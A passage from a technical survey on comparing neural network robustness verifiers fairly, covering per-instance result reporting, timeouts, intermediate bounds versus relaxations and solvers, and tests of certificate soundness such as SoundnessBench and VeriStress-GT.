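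It also leaves out GCP-CROWN, but explains why. Chiu and colleagues say that GCP-CROWN "cannot generate proper cuts" for Euclidean perturbations. They had dealt with this in 2025 by adding the Euclidean constraint to the integer program that produces the cuts. GCP-CROWN then certified 41% on the MLP, more than β-CROWN or BICCOS.

The 2026 paper does not explain what was wrong with that solution. If the cuts were only weak, GCP-CROWN's certificates would still be valid, because a cut that holds for the box around a ball also holds for the ball. The method could then have stayed in the table as a weak competitor. If the cuts were invalid, some of the 2025 results may be wrong.

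The omission could affect the ranking on this one network. Without branch and bound, the new method certifies 44%, three points more than GCP-CROWN did in 2025. β-CROWN gained three points between the two papers, and a similar gain would have brought GCP-CROWN level with the new method.

### Repairing a comparison

The most useful fix is to publish the result for every instance. The file needs one row per class pair, with the network, image number, wrong class, radius, lower bound, running time and outcome. The outcome should distinguish a timeout from a crash and from an instance that nobody ran. For 200 images and ten classes, each verifier would need only 1,800 rows. With such files for the MLP, anyone could list the disputed images. The network file should also have a checksum, a short code computed from its contents, so that readers can confirm that two papers used the same weights.

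#### Comparing on the intersection

Results for each instance let readers compare two verifiers on the instances that both finished. In the example with easy and hard instances, this gives 2 for A and 1.5 for B, which is the correct order for those instances.

Averaging over the intersection leaves out the other half of the instances, where A returned a bound and B did not. A paper should therefore give the number of unfinished instances next to the average. Otherwise a verifier that finishes only the easiest tenth of a benchmark could look as capable as one that finishes all of it.

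Intersections also become small when a table includes many methods. In the 2025 results, the MLP is the only network that every method finished. Comparing methods two at a time keeps more of the data, but the results may not form a ranking. Suppose A finishes instances 1 and 3, B finishes 1 and 2, and C finishes 2 and 3. A could beat B on instance 1, B could beat C on instance 2, and C could beat A on instance 3.

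#### Unfinished instances

For certified counts, a crash or an out-of-memory error should be treated like a timeout, which leaves the instance uncertified. In the example, A and B then each certify 100 of the 200 instances.

This rule should not apply to instances that researchers never meant to run. If a team decides in advance to test a slow method on only the first 100 of 1,000 images, the other 900 are not failures. The team should report every method's results on those 100 images, and can separately report the fast methods' results on all 1,000.

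Averages are harder because an unfinished instance has no bound. One solution is to use the bound from a fast method, such as interval arithmetic, whenever the main method fails. This is fair in that any user could do the same. But if interval arithmetic gave −10 on each of the hard instances, B's mean would fall to −4.25, and most of that value would come from interval arithmetic.

Quantiles can be compared without inventing values for the missing bounds. One can rank every missing bound below all the others and report, for example, the bound that a quarter of the instances exceed. If the bounds within each half of the example are all close to their mean, this quantile is about 2 for A and 1.5 for B. The method works as long as the missing instances all fall below the chosen quantile.

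#### Using a small set and a large one together

A large set of images is still useful when a slow method can run on only part of it. Suppose SDP-FO certifies six of the first 100 images that the LP relaxation does not, and the LP relaxation certifies none that SDP-FO does not. The LP relaxation certifies 38.9% of all 1,000 images, so a good estimate for SDP-FO on images in general is

$$38.9\% + 6\% = 44.9\%$$

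The estimate's standard error is about 2.7 points, compared with about 5 for SDP-FO's result on the 100 images alone. The estimate is more precise because the large set shows whether the first 100 images are unusually easy or hard. The six-image difference is invented because the SDP-FO paper does not give the overlap, but the paper could have reported the real difference without new experiments.

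#### Rerunning the baselines

Rerunning older methods on the same images and the same machine removes most of the remaining differences. In the 2026 paper, Chiu and colleagues reran β-CROWN, and their new method without branch and bound led it by five points on the MLP. The lead would have appeared to be eight points if they had copied β-CROWN's 36% from their own earlier paper.

A rerun can also make an older method look worse than it is, because a team rarely tunes a competing method as carefully as its own. The team should first try to reproduce some of the published results, ideally image by image. If it certifies fewer of the same images than the original paper reports, despite using at least as much computing time, its settings are probably wrong.

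Some methods take too long to rerun in full. Running SDP-FO on twenty instances would take at most about 60 GPU-hours, and the new method could then be compared with it directly on those instances. If even that is too much, the copied figure can go in a separate column with its source, the number of images, the time limit and the hardware.

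## Separating the relaxation from its inputs, solver and time limit

A verifier's lower bound depends on its relaxation, the intermediate bounds used to build that relaxation, how close the solver gets to the relaxation's optimum, and the time allowed. Running two verifiers on the same instances therefore does not show which has the tighter relaxation unless the other three factors are also the same.

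The margin worked out by hand earlier, ReLU(x + 0.5) − ReLU(x) + 0.1 on |x| ≤ 1, has a true minimum of 0.1. Suppose a verifier uses the triangle relaxation but has only the loose range −2 to 2 for the second ReLU's input. Suppose it also puts a line of slope 1 under the first ReLU without looking for a better slope. Its lower bound is then −0.9, which is 1.0 too low. That loss has three parts:

- The relaxation costs 0.25. Even with exact ranges and the best slope, the triangle gives −0.15.
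- The loose range costs another 0.5, because it lowers the relaxation's optimum to −0.65.
- The poor slope costs the last 0.25.

Interval arithmetic also gives −0.9 here, so anyone who saw only the final bounds would wrongly conclude that the triangle relaxation is no tighter. With more time, a verifier could split once at x = 0 and find better slopes, which would raise the bound to 0.1.

In general, write $R(B)$ for the relaxation's optimum with intermediate bounds $B$, and $B^*$ for the exact range of every neuron. For a lower bound $L$ and a true minimum $m^*$,

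$$m^* - L = \underbrace{m^* - R(B^*)}_{\text{relaxation}} + \underbrace{R(B^*) - R(B)}_{\text{inputs}} + \underbrace{R(B) - L}_{\text{solver}}$$

Researchers can bound the solver's error without solving the relaxation exactly. Any point that satisfies the relaxation's constraints has an objective value at or above the relaxation's minimum. If the solver returns a lower bound of −0.20 and such a point has a value of −0.14, the solver's bound is at most 0.06 below the minimum.

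### SDP-FO against an interior-point solver

One comparison between solvers in the SDP-FO paper mostly reflects a difference in their inputs. An interior-point solver can solve a small semidefinite program almost exactly, but its memory use grows with the fourth power of the number of neurons. Dathathri and colleagues proved that SDP-FO works on an equivalent relaxation, so with the same inputs both methods give the same bound once they reach the optimum. Yet on MLP-Adv, an adversarially trained MNIST network, the paper's main table gives a certified accuracy of 91.0% for SDP-FO and 82% for the interior-point solver, with the second figure copied from Raghunathan and colleagues.

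SDP-FO is a less exact solver than the interior-point method, so it should not lead by nine points. When the team ran both solvers on ten matched class pairs, SDP-FO's bounds were slightly worse, by 0.10 on average. The average gap between the interior-point bound and the attack bound was 0.80, which combines the looseness of the relaxation, the effect of its inputs and any weakness in the attack.

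Another experiment changed only the intermediate bounds. SDP-FO certified 83.0% on MLP-Adv with interval arithmetic, as in the earlier work, and 91.2% with CROWN, close to the PGD limit of 93.4%.

Dathathri and colleagues write in an appendix that their main experiments used interval arithmetic, but in the main text they describe initial bounds from CROWN. The result in the main table fits CROWN much better, since on 500 images 91.0% is one image away from 91.2% and 40 images away from 83.0%. About eight of the nine points therefore probably come from better inputs. The remaining point is within the standard error of 1.7 points for 500 images, and the copied figure is also rounded.

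The semidefinite relaxation's advantage over the linear one does not depend on tighter input bounds. The LP relaxation certified 26.6% on the same network, less than a third of what SDP-FO certified even with interval bounds, and the LP relaxation is unlikely to have had looser inputs than interval bounds.

The running times do not isolate the effect of the solver either. SDP-FO needed at most about 15 minutes per instance on a GPU, and the interior-point solver needed 25 minutes on a four-core processor, so the difference could come from the algorithm or the hardware.

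### Changing only the intermediate bounds

Good inputs can matter more than a tighter relaxation. *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* (De Palma, Behl and colleagues, 2021) compares two relaxations on a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of two ReLUs each. One is the triangle relaxation. The other, called the joint relaxation here, is tighter and treats a ReLU together with the weighted sum feeding it. In its original form, the joint relaxation takes each neuron's range from interval arithmetic over the previous layer alone. For one neuron that range is −2 to 3, while solving the triangle relaxation for the same neuron gives −0.5 to 2.25.

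The network's true minimum is −1. The triangle relaxation with the narrower range gives a lower bound of −1.2273, and the joint relaxation with the wider range gives a looser bound of −1.2857. De Palma and colleagues fixed this by adding the narrower ranges to the joint relaxation, which makes it at least as tight as the triangle relaxation.

A more recent experiment improves the intermediate bounds inside α,β-CROWN. The verifier normally computes them once, before branch and bound starts, because recomputing them for thousands of hidden neurons after every split takes too long. But each split narrows the possible inputs. In the two-ReLU example, the left half of the region has x ≤ 0, so the first ReLU's input can be at most 0.5 there instead of 1.5.

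*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) uses this information in two ways. Relaxed clipping shrinks the box of allowed inputs and re-evaluates each neuron's stored linear bounds on the smaller box. Complete clipping solves a small optimisation problem for each of the neurons that seem to matter most, which takes longer but gives tighter bounds.

The counts below are for β-CROWN and BICCOS on the 200 instances of the competition's 2024 cifar100 benchmark. Each verifier ran with and without clipping on the same hardware.

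| Verifier | Original intermediate bounds | With clipping |
|---|---|---|
| β-CROWN | 119 | 126 |
| BICCOS | 121 | 131 |

BICCOS's cuts add two certificates on their own, and clipping adds seven. Together they add 12, more than the sum of the two. If the researchers had published only the first and last of these numbers, readers could not have told that most of the gain depends on clipping. (Clipping also discards a piece of the search outright when the smaller box turns out to be empty, so not all of its gain comes from intermediate bounds.)

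Tighter inputs do not always save time. On lsnc, a benchmark of neural controllers, complete clipping needed 5.3 million sub-problems, while the best version of relaxed clipping needed 66.4 million. The total time fell only from 98 to 84 seconds, because each sub-problem took much longer. On nn4sys, which tests networks used in computer systems, complete clipping reduced the number of sub-problems by 7% and raised the time from 1,166 to 2,846 seconds. The two methods verified the same number of instances on each benchmark.

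### Changing the solver or the relaxation

De Palma and colleagues gave every method in their main experiments the same intermediate bounds. For each neuron, they took the better of the bounds from interval arithmetic and from Wong and Kolter's method. They then compared several solvers on two relaxations:

| Method | Relaxation | Solver |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi Planet | Triangle | Commercial LP solver |
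| Gurobi 1 cut | Triangle plus one inequality of the joint relaxation per neuron | Commercial LP solver |
| BDD+ and Big-M | Triangle | Dual solvers |
| Active Set and Saddle Point | Joint | Dual solvers |

Like SDP-FO, the dual solvers can stop at any step and still give a valid bound. The team tuned BDD+ and Big-M to the same average running time. Both solve the triangle relaxation with the same inputs, so any difference in their bounds comes from the solver. Big-M's bounds were slightly better on average, and both methods came close to the optimum Gurobi found, in about a tenth of the time.

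In their other 2021 paper, De Palma and colleagues proved something similar about two dual formulations of the triangle relaxation. Both have the same optimum, but for every bound the older formulation gives before reaching it, the newer one has a corresponding bound at least as tight. The choice between them therefore matters only when the solver stops early, as it usually does.

Active Set begins with 500 steps of Big-M and then adds inequalities from the joint relaxation a few at a time. After 600 steps in total, its average bound was better than Gurobi 1 cut's, in about a twentieth of the time. Two or four times as much computing improved the bound further. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the solver, because Active Set could add up to seven inequalities per neuron and Gurobi only one.

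When the team picked inequalities at random, instead of picking those that the current solution violated most, the bounds were only slightly better than the triangle relaxation's.

The ranking of the two new solvers depended on the time allowed. With 80 steps, Active Set clearly improved on Big-M in the same time, while Saddle Point rarely did. With more steps, Saddle Point came close to Active Set. Starting Saddle Point from a few Active Set steps gave tighter average bounds than Active Set alone in the same time.

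The joint relaxation took so much computation that De Palma and colleagues shortened the CIFAR-10 test set. They used the first 2,567 images for a normally trained network at ε = 5/255 and the first 4,129 for an adversarially trained one at ε = 12/255. All the methods ran on the shortened sets, and the team compared the bounds problem by problem, so the cut did not favour any method. (They describe these as upper bounds on the margin, but the same relaxations provide lower bounds too.)

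Comparing verifiers before and after optimisation is another way to find out what the solver contributes. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026) did this in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* for networks that use smooth functions instead of ReLUs. Their method, SLiR, fixes the slope of a line and then shifts the line until it lies entirely above or below the function. The table shows how many of 100 MNIST images SLiR and α-CROWN certified with their starting slopes and after 20 steps of gradient-based optimisation.

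| Function | α-CROWN, start | α-CROWN, 20 steps | SLiR, start | SLiR, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 27 | 33 | 29 | 33 |
| Tanh | 10 | 20 | 16 | 21 |
| GELU | 64 | 70 | 72 | 75 |
| LiSHT | 0 | 9 | 81 | 86 |

On the sigmoid network, SLiR's lead disappears after optimisation, so it probably came from better starting slopes. On LiSHT, the function x·tanh(x), 20 optimisation steps barely reduce the gap. α-CROWN has no special relaxation for LiSHT and breaks it into simpler functions, which probably makes the relaxation much looser.

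SLiR and α-CROWN still compute their intermediate bounds with different relaxations, so part of the gap on LiSHT may come from these inputs. SLiR also took longer to run 20 steps on all the sigmoid instances, at 4,966 seconds compared with 3,185 for α-CROWN on the same number of processor cores. In equal time, α-CROWN could have taken about 11 more steps.

### Hardware and tuning

Comparing a GPU method with a CPU method measures the hardware as well as the algorithm. De Palma and colleagues ran their dual solvers on a GPU and Gurobi on four CPU cores. They repeated the test with Active Set and Saddle Point on the CPU. On the normally trained network, Active Set still gave better bounds than Gurobi 1 cut in less time, and Saddle Point's combination of speed and tightness was comparable to Gurobi's. The twentyfold speed-up therefore comes partly from the algorithm and partly from the GPU.

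Zhou and colleagues report an even larger factor for the optimisation step in complete clipping. Their GPU solver took 0.0028 seconds per round and Gurobi 2.47 seconds, about 880 times as long, although they stopped Gurobi after ten iterations. The mean errors were similar, at 0.00085 and 0.0007. A user with a GPU would see this speed-up, but it does not show that the algorithm itself is 880 times faster. (The verification competition's equal-cost machines don't separate the algorithm from the hardware either.)

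Tuning can also favour one method. De Palma and colleagues chose their solvers' settings, such as step sizes, on a small subset of the CIFAR-10 test set. This can make a method look better on the tuning images than it would on new ones, although its dual bounds remain valid. If ten settings are equally good in general and their certified counts vary by chance with a standard deviation of two images, the best of the ten will certify about three more images than the average setting.

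The adversarially trained network is a useful check because the team reused the settings from the normally trained one. Active Set still beat Gurobi 1 cut in a fraction of the time, but by a smaller average margin. On an MNIST network, the team kept most of the settings, but Active Set needed 2,500 steps instead of 600 to achieve the same relative improvement over Gurobi.

Tuning on separate images from the same dataset would avoid most of this problem. A paper should also say how much tuning the competing methods received. BDD+ used settings that an earlier paper had found for the same datasets, so it had no obvious disadvantage.

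### Reporting the time

The usual measure for complete verifiers is the time to a decision. De Palma and colleagues put their bounding methods into the same branch-and-bound program and ran it on 100 class pairs for each OVAL network, with a one-hour limit. The table shows the results for the Base network. The methods with Active Set use Big-M on sub-problems that look easy. The last column is calculated from the published averages, counting each timeout as 3,600 seconds.

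| Bounding method | Average sub-problems | Timed out | Average time, all | Average time, solved only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big-M | 68,582 | 19% | 827 s | 176 s |
| Active Set, 100 steps | 10,449 | 7% | 415 s | 175 s |
| Active Set, 600 steps | 4,806 | 6% | 360 s | 153 s |
| Active Set, 1,650 steps | 7,485 | 6% | 463 s | 263 s |
| Gurobi Planet and 1 cut | 1,572 | 15% | 949 s | 481 s |

If the paper had left out the timeouts, Big-M and the 100-step version of Active Set would have looked equally fast. With timeouts included, Active Set takes about half as long on average, because it solves 12 more of the 100 instances. This average understates its advantage, since an instance that times out after an hour might have needed a day.

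*Clip-and-Verify* includes average times for verified instances only, which can make an improvement look like a slowdown. On the oval22 benchmark, adding clipping to BICCOS raised the number of verified instances from 25 to 27 and the average time from 32 to 46 seconds. If the original 25 took as long as before, the two new ones took about 231 seconds each. Averaging only over instances that both versions verified would have avoided this.

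The number of sub-problems can also be misleading. Gurobi used the fewest in the table but was the slowest method. Its count is low partly because counting stops when a search times out, and a slow method may not have got far by then. The 1,650-step version of Active Set used more sub-problems than the 600-step version, although its bounds are tighter. The program uses the tighter method only where the estimated reduction in the search makes up for the extra time, so it probably used the 1,650-step version less often.

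The best number of steps varied between networks. Using 600 steps instead of 100 reduced the average time on Base and Deep but raised it from 163 to 181 seconds on Wide. De Palma and colleagues found that the extra steps helped on hard instances and wasted time on easy ones.

A plot of the share of instances solved against time, often called a cactus plot, shows such differences directly. Let $S(t)$ be the share solved within time $t$, and let $T$ be the time limit. The average time with timeouts counted at the limit is

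$$\int_0^T \big(1 - S(t)\big)\, dt$$

which is the area between the curve and the 100% line. Two curves that cross can have the same average.

On Base, the verifier ERAN solved 95% of the instances within an hour and the 100-step version of Active Set solved 93%, but Active Set was faster on most of them. A short time limit would therefore put Active Set ahead. The time at which ERAN overtakes Active Set is uncertain, because ERAN's results came from the 2020 competition and a different machine. A cactus plot sorts each verifier's times separately, so the fiftieth instance on one curve may not be the fiftieth on another, and the plot cannot replace the results for each instance.

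Even a very long time limit can affect the result. On a drone-control problem with a three-day limit, relaxed clipping finished after 58 hours and complete clipping after 22. Relaxed clipping would have timed out under a one-day limit.

For incomplete verifiers, the equivalent plot shows the average lower bound against time on a fixed set of class pairs. Any solver that produces valid bounds as it runs can supply the data in a single run if it saves its best bound at several times, for example after 1, 10 and 100 seconds. If two solvers use the same relaxation and inputs, their curves should level off at the same height, and the better solver's curve should get there sooner. If one curve levels off higher, either the relaxation or the intermediate bounds must differ. The plot should also include the time spent computing the intermediate bounds, because a method whose inputs take longer to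 compute starts later.

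## Checking that the certificates are correct

All the comparisons so far assume that the lower bounds are valid. If a verifier's bounds are too high, its average and its number of positive bounds both rise, so a faulty verifier can score best on both measures.

Lowering the two-ReLU margin from earlier by 0.2 gives ReLU(x + 0.5) − ReLU(x) − 0.1 on |x| ≤ 1. Its true minimum is −0.1, so the network is not robust. Suppose a verifier splits the region at x = 0, but a bug makes it skip the left half. The margin is 0.4 everywhere on the right half, so the verifier returns 0.4 and certifies the network. On the original margin, the same bug gives a bound of 0.6 instead of 0.1. The certificate is correct in that case, but the bound is 0.5 too high.

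In the 2023 verification competition, Marabou reported certificates for every instance in a benchmark of vision transformers, and no other tool could refute any of them. The certificates later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver, as Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) recount in *SoundnessBench*.

### Where the errors come from

Computers usually store numbers in floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, and round after every operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In single precision, $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ gives 0, because the format cannot represent $2^{24} + 1$ exactly. Doing the subtraction first gives 1.

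A verifier can stay sound by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) reports that most fast verifiers did not account for rounding at the time. Verifiers that call a linear or integer-programming solver are also subject to its tolerances, since such solvers accept points that violate a constraint very slightly.

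Jia and Rinard showed how to turn these tiny errors into false certificates. They worked with MIPVerify, a complete verifier that relies on a commercial integer-programming solver, and proceeded in three steps:

1. They darkened a test image until MIPVerify only just certified it.
2. They used MIPVerify to find the point in the region where the margin was closest to zero.
3. They added random changes of at most $2 \times 10^{-7}$ to patches of that image until the real network misclassified it.

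Jia and Rinard's attack worked on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks with several implementations of the same convolution. Each implementation rounds differently, so each needed its own adversarial images. They also made CROWN produce an incorrect result, but they had to design the network themselves to do it.

Errors this small probably have little effect on a comparison that uses ordinary test images, because few of those images have a minimum margin so close to zero. The errors matter more when someone chooses the images or the network to exploit them.

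Coding mistakes are a bigger threat to a ranking because they can shift a bound by any amount and can affect every network with a certain type of layer.

### The verified network and the deployed one

A correct proof about a network's formula may not hold for the program that runs it. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that behave well in exact arithmetic but change their answers in a particular computing environment. This is possible because a neuron that computes the sum above outputs 1 in exact arithmetic and 0 in single precision, and later layers can turn that difference into a change of class.

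Every verifier they tested failed to detect such networks. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic would not help, because the deployed network would still round its results. Since all the tested verifiers have this problem, it is little help in deciding which is better, but it limits what a user can conclude from any of their certificates.

One alternative is to verify the code itself. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*. One of their examples is SoftSign, the function x/(|x| + 1). In exact arithmetic it never decreases as x grows, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.0000029. This happens because adding 1 takes the denominator past 16, where 32-bit numbers are twice as far apart, and the denominator rounds up.

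NeuroCodeBench 2.0 consists of 912 C programs, from single activation functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. Its developers determined the correct verdict for each program in advance, for example by designing the program to have a known verdict or by trying every possible input. They ran eight general-purpose software verifiers, which on average gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs and an incorrect one on 3%, so about one in five verdicts was wrong.

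The tools could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time, so they cannot yet check the certificates in the comparisons discussed here. They may improve, since most of them did much better on neural network code in 2024 than in 2023, after the team released an earlier version of the benchmark.

### Attacking every certified instance

The easiest check is to run a strong attack, such as PGD from many starting points, on every instance that a verifier certifies. The attack must use the same network file and region as the verifier. A single misclassified input inside the region refutes the certificate.

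The attack bounds are useful even when the network is robust. A valid lower bound cannot exceed them, so a script can check every class pair for violations. In the example with the forgotten half, the original network has no adversarial examples, but any attack that reaches x = −0.6 finds a margin of 0.1, which shows that the verifier's bound of 0.6 is wrong. An attack that gets stuck on the flat part, where the margin is 0.6, does not reveal the error.

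Attacks can also refute old claims. BM-Full's certified accuracy, for example, was higher than the upper bound that a later attack placed on its robust accuracy. But failing to find an adversarial example doesn't prove that a certificate is correct, and attacks have rounding errors too. In 2026 the competition began to treat borderline counterexamples separately. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, a counterexample that violates the property only within a tolerance of $10^{-4}$ earns full points but cannot make another tool's proof count as wrong.

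### Comparing verifiers with each other

If one verifier certifies an instance and another refutes it, at least one of them is wrong, and running the reported counterexample through the network usually shows which. In 2026, NeuralSAT received 86 penalties for wrong answers or missing counterexamples on safeNLP, the text-classification benchmark, and scored 0 there. If those 86 answers had been "unknown" instead, it would have scored about 89 and finished third overall, just ahead of PyRAT.

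Comparing two verifiers' results can miss an error when both use the same faulty code. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both compute bounds with the auto_LiRPA library, so a mistake in the library can make them agree on a false certificate.

It also fails when only one verifier can solve an instance. This happened on the vit benchmark in 2026, where ACT certified all 200 instances and the second-best tool, α,β-CROWN, certified 123. On some other image benchmarks, ACT certified far fewer instances than the best tools, such as 2 against 25 on cora.

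ACT may simply have a method that suits transformers. Its developers say it also checks for unsoundness by comparing sampled runs of the network with its computed bounds. But the result looks much like Marabou's in 2023, and because the known adversarial examples had been filtered out of vit, other tools were unlikely to refute a false certificate. ACT did not enter the competition's SoundnessBench category, which tests for this kind of error.

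The result also affects other tools' scores. α,β-CROWN scored 61.5 on vit because ACT set the highest total, and would have scored 100 without ACT.

### Networks with hidden counterexamples

Zhou and colleagues designed SoundnessBench to catch false certificates that attacks and comparisons miss. They hid a known counterexample in each of a set of instances built on small networks, so any certificate for one of these instances must be false.

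To hide a counterexample, they chose a random point near a corner of the input region and gave it a wrong label. They then trained the network to misclassify that point while correctly classifying every altered input that PGD found in the region. To keep the misclassification narrow, the training stopped increasing the wrong class's lead once it reached 0.01.

These goals conflict, and the network tended to forget old attack points as it learned new ones. The team therefore trained it on attack points from up to 300 recent rounds at once. In tests on one architecture, training with only the newest attack point produced no hidden counterexamples.

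They kept a counterexample only if neither PGD, with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, nor AutoAttack, a collection of attacks, could find it. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks. They also included 260 ordinary instances so that developers could not assume that every instance has a counterexample.

Three of the four verifiers they tested gave false certificates:

- α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each certified all ten instances with hidden counterexamples on two networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each small window of values with its mean. (These figures are for splitting on neurons; splitting on the input gave fewer false certificates.)
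- The 2023 version of Marabou certified 29 of 30 such instances on one network with tanh activations and two vision transformers.
- PyRAT gave no false certificates, and neither did the 2024 version of Marabou.

The first error came from auto_LiRPA, which handled pooling windows as if they never overlapped. Its developers have since fixed this. The cause of Marabou's error is unknown, although its developers suspect the connection to an external solver.

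The 2023 version of Marabou certified all of the ordinary transformer instances, while α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT certified none. A comparison based only on these instances would have ranked Marabou first, even though that version was faulty.

A verifier that never certifies anything passes this test automatically, so passing is weaker evidence than failing. PyRAT and both versions of Marabou, for example, gave no false certificates on the average-pooling networks, but they also certified none of the ordinary instances there.

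Zhou and colleagues also planted errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to see how large the errors had to be before the test detected them. On four convolutional networks, they shrank the input region and all the intermediate bounds, and the first false certificate appeared only at a reduction of 26% to 50%, depending on the network and verifier. When they made the verifiers discard random pieces of the search, the first false certificate appeared at 38% to 45%. A verifier could therefore skip a third of its search and still pass on these networks, probably because its bounds on the rest were too loose to certify anything.

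Verifiers may also eventually find the hidden counterexamples. Verifiers missed most of these in the original tests, but on the competition's 60 SoundnessBench instances in 2026, α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples and a newer tool, Vibecheck, found 39. The 2025 version contained only instances with counterexamples, as Kaulen and colleagues acknowledge, so a team could have avoided errors by never certifying anything. The 2026 version evidently includes robust instances too, since five tools certified 14 each. α,β-CROWN, whose team had proposed the benchmark in 2025, gave one wrong answer and lost first place on SoundnessBench to Vibecheck.

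### Networks with proven robustness

VeriStress-GT, a framework that Troxell and colleagues introduced in May 2026, instead generates instances that are robust by design, so any "not robust" verdict must be false. It has nine ways of building such instances.

The exact-radius construction takes a small ReLU network and uses an integer program to find the smallest change that makes a given wrong class score at least as high as the correct one. If $t_k$ is that change for class $k$, the exact radius is

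$$r^* = \min_{k \neq y} t_k$$

and the network is robust at every radius below $r^*$. Choosing a radius just below $r^*$ makes the instance hard. For the lowered two-ReLU margin, with the unaltered input at x = 0, the margin reaches zero at x = −0.4, so $r^* = 0.4$. At 0.999 times this radius the true minimum is 0.0004, and a verifier that treats such a small number as zero will wrongly report that the network is not robust.

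The paired-bias construction uses two ReLUs with the same input $s$ but different biases, $b > c$. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s + b) - \mathrm{ReLU}(s + c) \ge 0$$

for every $s$. The correct class's score is a positive constant Γ plus the average of many such differences, and every other score is 0. The margin is therefore never below Γ, whatever the input. But a relaxation that treats the two ReLUs separately can produce a negative bound. The original two-ReLU margin is the smallest case, with b = 0.5, c = 0 and Γ = 0.1. Its triangle bound of −0.15 shows the difficulty.

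Troxell and colleagues generated 225 instances and ran the same five verifiers as on mnist_fc and oval21, with a limit of 600 seconds per instance.

| Verifier | Certified | False "not robust" verdicts | Timed out or unknown | Error or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
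| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

Troxell and colleagues attribute many of the eight false verdicts to numerical tolerances. Several verifiers gave these verdicts when the radius was 0.999 times the exact radius. These errors lower a verifier's certified count, so they cannot give it an advantage in a comparison.

Testing only on robust instances cannot expose false certificates, because a program that printed "robust" every time would score 225 out of 225. Troxell and colleagues found a false certificate only when they also tried radii slightly above the exact radius, where a counterexample must exist.

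The cause was a preliminary step in one unnamed open-source verifier. This step checked the wrong classes one by one but returned only the result for the last. The verifier could therefore certify an image that had an adversarial example for the third class if the last class was impossible. The corrected version reports "not robust" as soon as it finds that any wrong class is possible, and certifies only after ruling out all of them.

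Some of the known answers in VeriStress-GT are more certain than others. The exact radius comes from a numerical solver, whose tolerance could matter very close to $r^*$. For the 22 instances with polynomial networks, the team searched each region from 50 random starting points and kept the instance if the margin did not come close to zero. This is good evidence of robustness, but not a proof. The paired-bias instances do have a proof, at least in exact arithmetic.

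A thorough test therefore needs both kinds of instance, with the same types of layer as the networks in the comparison. The competition's organisers plan to use known answers where they exist. Their longer-term goal is independently checkable proofs, which would also help, but Zhou and colleagues note that existing methods for producing them work only with particular verifiers.

### Certificates that hold with 99% confidence

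Some certificates are designed to give weaker guarantees. Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025) introduced PT-LiRPA in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*. It runs the network on random inputs from the region and estimates each hidden neuron's range from the observed values. It then uses these ranges in ordinary bound propagation.

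Sampling alone can only make a range too narrow, because every sampled value is one the neuron can take. Narrower ranges give higher bounds, so without a correction, the errors all make the method look better in a comparison.

The basic guarantee comes from a classical result on tolerance limits. Suppose we draw $n$ random inputs from the region and record a neuron's lowest value. If the part of the region with the lowest values makes up a share $1 - R$ of the whole, the chance that all $n$ inputs miss it is $R^n$. To be 99% confident that the neuron falls below the recorded value on at most 0.1% of the region, we need $0.999^n \le 0.01$, which takes at least 4,603 samples.

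Adversarial examples could easily fit into that remaining 0.1%, and the result does not limit how far below the recorded value the neuron can fall. Marzari and colleagues therefore bound the error using extreme value theory, which estimates the extremes of a distribution from a sample. They conclude that, with high probability, the estimated ranges hold for the entire region.

They argue that such certificates should complement formal ones. Formal methods scale poorly, provide little information beyond the largest radius they can certify, and treat a single adversarial input the same as a large unsafe region. PT-LiRPA can give an answer with at least 99% confidence on some competition instances that formal verifiers leave undecided. Its certified radii were up to 3.62 times as large as those from deterministic verifiers.

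That is a reasonable case for using the method, especially when the alternative is no answer. But the factor of 3.62 compares two different kinds of claim, and Marzari and colleagues say they do not aim to compare probabilistic methods with provable ones. A deterministic certificate from a sound verifier rules out every adversarial example in the region, while a probabilistic certificate leaves a stated chance that the claim is false.

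That chance adds up over a test set. If each of 200 certificates independently had a 1% chance of being false, we would expect two false ones, and the probability that all 200 were true would be 13%. Results tables should therefore give probabilistic certificates their own column and state the confidence level and whether it applies to each image or to all of them together.
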